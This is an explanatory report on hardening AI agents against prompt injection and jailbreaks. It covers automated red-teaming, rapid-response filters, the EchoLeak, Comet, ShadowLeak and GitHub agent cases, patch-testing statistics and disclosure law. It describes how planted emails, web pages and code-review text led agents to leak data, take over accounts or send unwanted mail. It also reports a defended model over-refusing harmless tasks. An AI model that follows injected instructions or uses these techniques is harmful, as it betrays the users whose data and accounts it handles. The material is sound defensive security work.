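OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle in which a language model finds most of the new attacks. Atlas is a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained that language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks so that it would produce more like them.

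Before settling on an injection, OpenAI's own attacker can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator returns everything the browser agent would do in response, including the agent's reasoning, and the attacker revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker should find weaknesses sooner than an outside attacker would.

One attack it found was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, focusing on the attacks that the previous version failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around the model. Staff can put any new methods that real attackers use through the same loop.

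OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to avoid broad requests, such as telling it to handle all their email. That advice makes sense only if some attacks will get past the new model. Like Google, OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update.

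### How a filter learns a class of attack from a few cases

An operator that has just captured its first example of an attack has far too little data to train a classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) addressed this by having a language model write more examples. They studied six known jailbreak strategies, including putting a harmful request into a cipher and leading up to it over several turns.

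For each strategy, Peng and colleagues gave the language model a successful jailbreak. The model summarised how the jailbreak worked, then wrote about 1,000 versions with other harmful goals. The researchers used these versions and a collection of harmless prompts to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter input filter. They set the filter's threshold so that refusals of harmless prompts stayed at about the previous level.

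Given one example of each attack strategy, the defense cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues found that the success rate of altered versions, such as those using a different cipher, fell by a factor of more than 15. Of 1,000 attacks that would have worked before, about four of the same kind would still succeed, or 64 of the altered kind.

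A language model given the same examples wrote regular expressions to block the attacks. After one example, these cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the fine-tuned filter did. That fits Google's practice of using a regular expression first and later replacing it with the classifier.

Peng and colleagues assumed that a later check would reveal which jailbreaks had succeeded, but an operator with poor logs may have no example to start from. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was studying the new filter to find a way past it.

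Anthropic has since adopted the method for some of its safeguards, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The security company Sangfor has used a more automated version since April 2026 to update a filter for jailbreaks and harmful content. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes that version in detail.

Sangfor's staff confirm that something has got past the filter and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. The system runs the current filter on these samples and keeps all those the filter misclassified or classified with low confidence, plus a smaller share of the easy ones. It then trains a new filter from the original base model, using these samples and those kept from earlier rounds. If a round goes badly, Sangfor can discard the new filter and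 keep the old one.

| | Manual process | Automated process |
|---|---|---|
| Time per new threat | 40–90 hours | 16–24 hours |
| Staff time | Most of it | About 2 hours |
| Threats handled | 3–4 a month | 14 of 15 in two months |

The one failure was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that write the samples did poorly.

A new filter goes live only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and its score on each earlier threat falls by no more than five points. The second condition is easy to forget during an incident, but without it, a patch for the new attack could let an earlier one through again.

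Other researchers are applying the idea to prompt injections. When the system in *CAITLYN* (2026) misses an injection, it writes a new detection skill and checks it. *WARD* (2026) repeatedly retrains a filter for web agents, each time on the attacks that got past the previous version.

Huang and colleagues found that an attacker can poison a filter through the captured attacks it learns from, so those attacks need the same checks as any other training data. Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation at the start of each round for this reason.

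### When more captured attacks don't help

A defender can save every attack that works and train the model on all of them. He et al. tested this in November 2026 with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which they ran against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and yielded 4,282.

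The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. They counted the result of the most successful attack. The copy trained on the larger collection followed the injection in 19 tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller one did so in 11.

They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates the correct actions. The last column gives results for their own attack tool, part of a system called PIPETTE.

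| Tasks hijacked, out of 40 | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models, and it gave the worse result in three of the four rows. But in three rows the two tools differ by only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 11 and 19 may be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten if the two copies were equally vulnerable and the tasks independent. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the researchers picked them because simple attacks had already worked there on the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

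The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a bigger collection does harm, but better evidence that size alone doesn't help much, since adding two thirds more attacks brought no visible benefit.

He and colleagues think the larger collection mostly repeated the same tricks. Training an attack tool with rewards does little to push it toward new tricks once it finds one that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text even when the trick is the same. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its variety feature by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

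To check, He and colleagues had a language model describe the method behind each attack, then condensed the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. A second model rated from 0 to 1 how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's also stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. Nobody has compared these ratings with human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that repetition explains the whole difference.

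PIPETTE's attack tool earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that isn't yet on its list. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other two attack tools, and training on them gave the best result in every comparison. So a large collection of attacks is fine if the attacks are varied.

The other half of PIPETTE trains the agent to check whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. During training, the system also scores individual words of the agent's output, favouring those that become more likely when the agent is told to ignore the injection.

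The full system did well against attackers who revised their injections up to 250 times per task. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the number of hijacked tasks fell from 37 of 40 to 4. But the attacking model had only four billion parameters, and a stronger one might find more injections that work. He and colleagues also ran just one round, so they never collected new attacks against the hardened agent to retrain it.

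An operator can apply the main lesson without this machinery by sorting captured attacks by method before training a model on them. Fifty rewordings of a false claim of authority then count as one method, and staff can see which methods are missing.

### EchoLeak, from report to fix

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data without the recipient clicking anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, followed the instructions hidden in it, and put private details into an outgoing request. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

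Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct what happened next:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Security builds a working example and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft has begun partial repairs |
| May | Microsoft deploys the full fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim Security publish the flaw |

Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It rated the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

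A server-side fix reaches every customer at once, and no one has to install anything. But customers had no patch to apply during the roughly four months before the fix arrived, and they were safe mainly because nobody else seems to have found the flaw.

EchoLeak got past three safeguards. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, a filter on Copilot's answers missed the link, and the domain allowlist didn't block the request because it went out through an approved Microsoft service. Each safeguard worked against the obvious version of an attack but failed against a variation. Fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack, but an attacker might then have found another variation.

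Microsoft had already fixed a similar leak in the same product in July 2024. *Trust No AI* describes that attack, from February 2024, which also began with an email and took data from the inbox but needed the user to click a link. Six months after the fix, Aim Security had a version that worked without a click.

As a deeper change, Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping email from outside the company separate from internal documents in Copilot's prompt and limiting what Copilot does with that email. They accept that Copilot would then sometimes overlook relevant information.

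### Patches that left another route open

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet would follow instructions hidden in a page when the user asked for a summary (Chaikin and Sahib, *Agentic Browser Security*). In the demonstration, a comment on a public forum was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

Brave reported the flaw in Comet on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity introduced a fix two days later. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. Another test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. It then tested again, found that Comet was still open to this kind of attack, and reported the problem a second time.

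Perplexity had been repairing the way Comet handled the text of a page. On 1 October, Brave found that hostile text could also reach Comet through screenshots of pages, PPC Land reports.

The security company Radware found that an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which searches the web and a user's connected accounts, send private data from the inbox to an outside server. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that OpenAI had already restricted the addresses from which a user's browser would load images, because earlier attacks had leaked data that way. Radware saw no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent itself could open from OpenAI's servers. A company's own security software couldn't detect those requests because they never passed through the company's network.

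Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Later that month, OpenAI received a report of a successor called ZombieAgent. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, ChatGPT by then refused to add data to a web address, but it could still leak data slowly by opening addresses that an attacker had prepared. OpenAI patched this second flaw in mid-December, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January.

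In both products, the first patch stopped the reported attack, but a close variant still worked. A tester can look for variants by listing the ways hostile text can get in and the ways data can get out. At the property firm, hostile text might arrive in an email, an attachment, a calendar invitation or a web page, and data might leave by email, web request, image loading or a shared file, which makes 16 combinations. A patch that blocks outgoing email to strangers closes four of them, and the firm still has to test the other twelve.

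It also helps to have someone other than its author test the patch. Brave had a commercial interest in finding faults in Comet, which may be part of why it kept looking.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the firm tries the attack on its patched assistant 300 times and it fails every time. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is:

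(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts approximates this upper limit.

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Clean attempts in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks at that rate |
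|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

At half a minute per test, 300 tests take two and a half hours on one machine and 30,000 take more than ten days. The firm can shorten the testing time by running tests in parallel. It can also limit the number of attempts an attacker gets, for instance by holding all mail from a sender after the first detected injection.

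If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the attack still works, and its true success rate could be as high as 1.6%. The successful attempt is also the best clue to what the patch missed.

Few published tests are large enough to support a claim of near-perfect protection. One exception is *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked the model's answers before the user saw them, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That result puts the highest plausible leak rate at about 0.02%. However, the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, and software can recognise a known secret more easily than it can judge whether an arbitrary sentence is private.

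### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. In practice, the result depends heavily on the wording. Suppose 1% of all possible wordings always get past the patch and the rest never do. An attacker who sends 100 copies of one email has a 1% chance of success, while one who sends 100 differently worded emails has a 63% chance.

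Testers can also mislead themselves by repeating the same attacks. If the firm's 300 tests consist of ten wordings tried 30 times each, it has learned a lot about those ten wordings but has a sample of only ten from which to judge others. If the patch blocks all ten, that result is still compatible with it letting through up to 26% of other wordings. Repeats are useful because the model's output varies from run to run, but they can't replace testing a wider range of wordings.

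*BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out that a fixed test tries each injection exactly as written, whereas a real attacker can learn from failures and revise it until it works. Later attempts therefore have a better chance than the first. The paper's adaptive test automates this revision. A critic works out why an attempt failed, a generator rewrites the injection, and the search occasionally returns to earlier versions so that it doesn't get stuck on one idea.

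Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. On Qwen3.6-27B with PIPETTE's training, prewritten attacks succeeded 0.48% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker with 248 attempts per task would hijack about 70% of tasks. The stronger of the two adaptive attacks made up to 248 attempts per task and hijacked 2 of 40 tasks. The comparison is rough because the attacks and tasks were different, but it suggests that tasks vary widely in how easy they are to hijack, with some secure against nearly every attack.

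A single average would hide this, so the firm should record results separately for each wording, method and task, then spend most of its remaining tests on whatever came closest to failing. At least some of the tests should come from a person or program that knows how the patch works and can revise its attempts, because published defences have done much worse against such attackers.

### Retesting harmless tasks

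An assistant that refuses every request would pass all of these tests, and a patch can unintentionally push a system in that direction. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate correct actions during RL-Hammer's attacks, the number of harmless tasks it completed fell from 39 of 97 to 15. They suggest that a model trained this way may learn to give up whenever a document contains something phrased as a command, as ordinary office emails often do.

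PIPETTE avoided this loss. Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 harmless tasks after the full training, compared with 60 before it. A difference of three tasks is well within the range of chance, so the result shows only that the patch did no large damage. With 97 tasks, the margin of error on a completion rate is about ten percentage points either way, so a patch that broke one task in twenty could easily go unnoticed in the total. Testers can learn more by running the same tasks several times each before and after the patch and looking at the ones whose results changed.

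Harmless requests that resemble the attack need their own tests. When Sangfor updated its filter for jailbreaks that use role-play, the share of harmless role-play prompts it blocked fell from 67% to 1.7%. Sangfor had included harmless role-play in the training data so that the filter wouldn't learn to treat all role-play as dangerous.

The firm should also test whether the assistant can still complete the user's task during an attack. In He and colleagues' tests, the detector PromptGuard caused no problem on clean data, where Qwen3-4B completed 64% of its tasks with the detector running. Under attack, the rate fell to 26%, while the same model with no defence completed 44%. He and colleagues attribute this to detectors discarding the whole tool result when they flag it, including the part the user needs. Anyone who could get an injection into the firm's inbox could then stop the assistant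 from summarising the morning's mail, even if no bank details were leaked.

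## Who reports, who fixes and what is shared

The property management firm has patched its own assistant, but it can't fix everything the attack relied on. The attacker may still control the roofing contractor's mailbox, and only the model provider can train the model to resist that kind of email. Other companies may be receiving the same text, and the firm may have to tell a regulator about the stolen bank details.

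### Who can see and change what

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its model from many operators | The weights and its own filters |
| Operator | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and logs | Prompts, data, tools and permissions |
| Maker of a connected tool | Calls to the tool and what it returned | The tool's code and output |
| Owner of the page or mailbox | The hostile text, and perhaps who put it there | The text, and who may post or send |
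| User | Their own request and the answer | What they paste in and which accounts they connect |

Under CoSAI's division of duties, providers are responsible for the model, and consumers are responsible for prompts, filtering and monitoring. CoSAI also counts companies that build agents or host models for others as providers, so a company that builds its own agent on a rented model has duties as both a provider and a consumer.

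Under the framework, contracts should also state who does what in an incident. That works for the model provider and most tool makers, but the firm has no contract with a stranger whose web page contains a hostile comment.

The party that sees an attack often can't fix it. In the Alibaba Cloud case, the developer could read the hostile text, but only Alibaba Cloud could stop its server from sending it. Similarly, Microsoft can change Copilot's filters and tools, but in its *Copilot Bounty Program* rules it tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in the underlying OpenAI model directly to OpenAI.

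### From a private report to a public one

An outsider who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor tries to reproduce it, prepares a fix and agrees a publication date with the finder. Many vendors also pay for valid reports through bug bounty programmes. Once the flaw is public, it may get a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Security teams use the catalogue to check whether they are affected.

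The first obstacle to reporting a vulnerability can be finding someone to tell. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks.

A report also needs enough detail to reproduce the attack. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product, but most forms collect only the model's name. Microsoft asks for the conversation's identifier, which a Copilot user can get by typing "/id".

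Detail in a vulnerability report matters more now that vendors receive so many worthless ones. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported in October that Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. Any vendor with a public reporting form could face the same problem.

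The agreed delay gives the vendor time to protect users before attackers learn of the flaw. Google pays researchers only if they allow this time, but says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it doesn't try to control what they publish. For EchoLeak, the delay lasted about five months. If a flaw has no complete fix, waiting for one could postpone publication forever, so the researcher and vendor need to agree on a publication date or on a partial fix that is good enough.

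A researcher can also report a flaw through a third party. Mozilla's 0DIN programme pays for reports of flaws in other companies' AI products. It pays $5,000 to $15,000 for an attack that makes an application run unauthorised commands.

### Whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability

Vendors can correct a conventional vulnerability, but nobody can make a language model immune to injection, so some vendors argue that a successful injection merely demonstrates a known limitation. Piao and colleagues found that ten policies covered prompt injection and four excluded it, while three covered jailbreaking and eight excluded it. Vendors that excluded some kinds of AI flaw most often said the reports showed too little security impact or described expected behaviour. Two said they couldn't patch the problem.

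The rules of three large vendors depend mostly on who gets hurt:

| Vendor | What it accepts | What it usually excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Copilot programme (revised April 2026) | Injections with a security impact on someone other than the attacker | Injections that affect only the attacker, and leaks of the system prompt |
| OpenAI, safety programme (March 2026) | Outside text that hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time and causes harm or leaks data | Jailbreaks |
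| Google, AI programme (October 2025) | Attacks with effects such as changing a victim's account or data | Jailbreaks and other problems with content |

News reports seem to conflict on whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists it among the exclusions, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. Longpre and colleagues report more precisely that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three, sending content violations to a separate channel.

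Microsoft's November 2024 severity scale for AI flaws follows the same logic. Microsoft rates an injection that steals another user's data as critical if the victim doesn't have to click anything and important if they do. It treats an injection that only changes the model's output as a content issue. That could leave out serious attacks, such as one that makes an assistant give a tenant the wrong bank account for the rent.

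OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of prompt injections even if they don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, which avoids arguments over whether an injection counts as one. The programme requires an attack to work at least 50% of the time. This excludes reports that staff would struggle to reproduce, but also some dangerous attacks. For example, a malicious email that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

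Thacker (2025), a bug hunter, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that injection is usually the delivery mechanism and almost never the root cause. Thacker says that confusing the two costs researchers money and leads developers to fix the wrong things first. One example is a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, which GCVE lists as CVE-2026-78379. A crafted prompt could get an agent to run code without the required human approval, because one tool passed on a setting that switched the approval off. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. The model may be as easy to deceive as before, but a crafted prompt can no longer bypass the approval step in that way.

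Thacker's distinction works well for deciding what to repair but less well as a reason to reject a report, because a vendor may not know which part of its product to repair until it has seen the injection succeed.

### CVE numbers and quiet fixes

The organisations that run the CVE catalogue are still working out when an AI flaw should get a CVE number. According to CVE Board minutes, the people drafting a playbook on the question stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. In 2026 the CVE Program told researchers in a pilot with frontier AI companies that any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets its criteria should get a number, however minor. A flaw that untrusted input can reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation doesn't qualify.

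Vendors don't always follow that practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three coding agents by putting instructions in text on GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing and discussing code. He used places such as the title of a proposed code change. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent all gave up access keys.

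Anthropic paid Guan $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. Anthropic had rated the flaw in its agent as critical and added a warning to its documentation. None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number.

Customers run these agents in their own automated workflows and can stay on an old version without realising it. Security scanners look for CVE numbers, and the flaws in these agents didn't get any, so scanners wouldn't flag the old version. Microsoft did publish CVE numbers for three Copilot flaws in May 2026, as PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday* reports, although it had fixed them on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

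Users normally learn from a CVE record which version to install, but a vendor that has only made an attack harder may have no fully safe version to name. The vendor can still publish an advisory that lists the affected versions and the permissions to remove, which an operator could act on the same day.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). That would help with consistency, but a company that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products can still decide that a flaw doesn't qualify for one.

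### What others need to block the same attack

The firm knows several things that could help another company, and each is also of some use to an attacker.

| What the firm shares | What others can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The address that receives stolen data | Block it and search old logs for it | The attacker learns that it is time to change it |
| A pattern that matches the wording | Catch copies of the email | Which words to avoid |
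| A description of the method | Test their own systems and write variants for training a filter | The idea, which is often public already |
| The full email | Reproduce the attack exactly | A working attack, and perhaps private text |

Descriptions of attack methods go into MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Each technique, such as indirect prompt injection, has a fixed identifier, so two companies can tell when they are discussing the same kind of attack. Case studies describe how an attacker or researcher combined several techniques against a particular system. ATLAS entries cannot be loaded into a mail filter to block attacks.

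They need addresses, file hashes or detection rules for that. CoSAI recommends sharing these in STIX 2.1, a standard format for threat information that security software can read. A rule for the contractor's email might match the attacker's address, or white text that contains both a request to send a list and an email address. The second version would still work if the attacker changed the address, but would probably produce more false positives.

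CISA published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. Longpre and colleagues still found in June 2026 that AI flaw reporting made too little use of CISA, MITRE and similar bodies, and that many AI researchers didn't know about them. Long forms may also put people off. The ATLAS form has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, while OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields.

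Model providers share even less with each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that providers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the same attack could work on several models. Whoever finds a flaw has to fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to solve this by producing one machine-readable report that the finder can send to several recipients. It doesn't keep the reports, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. The researchers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

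When attacks reuse the same wording, as most known web injections do, one company's blocking rule could protect many others, so sharing it quickly is worth the risk that attackers will see it. A skilled attacker who sees the rule can reword the attack, but could probably get past the rule after a few attempts even without seeing it.

The full text is riskier to share because others can reuse it immediately. The firm could send it to the model provider and a closed group of defenders, and give the address and the pattern to a wider group. It could then wait to publish the method until the provider has responded or an agreed date has passed. CACAO, the playbook standard that CoSAI uses, supports labels that state how widely a recipient may share something. The firm has to trust recipients to follow these labels, so it should leave anything it can't risk leaking out of the file.

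The firm also has to protect its users when it shares details of the attack. The logs contain a clerk's request, ten unrelated emails and a list of tenants' bank details, none of which another company needs. CoSAI tells organisations to remove personal data before sharing, and acknowledges that the extra work discourages many from sharing at all. Building a short report from the hostile passage is easier than cleaning a complete log. Recipients should keep that passage away from their own AI assistants, which might follow its instructions.

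### Legal reporting duties

In the EU, three duties matter most here. Each depends on what the attack did, so they usually don't apply if a filter stopped it.

| Law | Who reports | To whom, and when | Does it cover a blocked attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The data protection authority, within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible | No, if nobody gained access to personal data and none was lost or altered |
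| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No, only serious incidents |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days | No, only serious incidents |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. If the property firm is in the EU, the two emails that sent tenants' bank details to the attacker clearly qualify. The firm's 72 hours to notify the authority start when it becomes aware of the breach. That may be well before it knows how the attack worked, so the law allows it to send further details later. It doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely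 to put anyone at risk, but that would be hard to argue when bank details have been stolen. If the risk to the tenants is high, the firm must tell them too.

The mail server refused the third email, so that email disclosed nothing to the attacker. But an injection can cause a personal data breach without sending anything out, for example by making an assistant change a tenant's record. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the duty to report to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Until such a change takes effect, the 72-hour rule applies.

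The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last category could include some leaks of private data. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but only to the providers of the most capable models. The property firm rents its model and has no duty under Article 55, though the provider may learn of an incident from the firm's report.

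The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An assistant that summarises a property firm's mail would probably not count as high-risk. A tool that scores CVs would count, so once the duties apply, a company using one would have to inform the tool's provider of any serious incident.

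Other laws may also apply. CoSAI lists the breach notification laws of all 50 US states and separate rules for health data, banks and critical infrastructure, and advises organisations to consult a lawyer. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors, also lets organisations voluntarily report near misses, so they can report an attack they blocked without showing that it harmed anyone.
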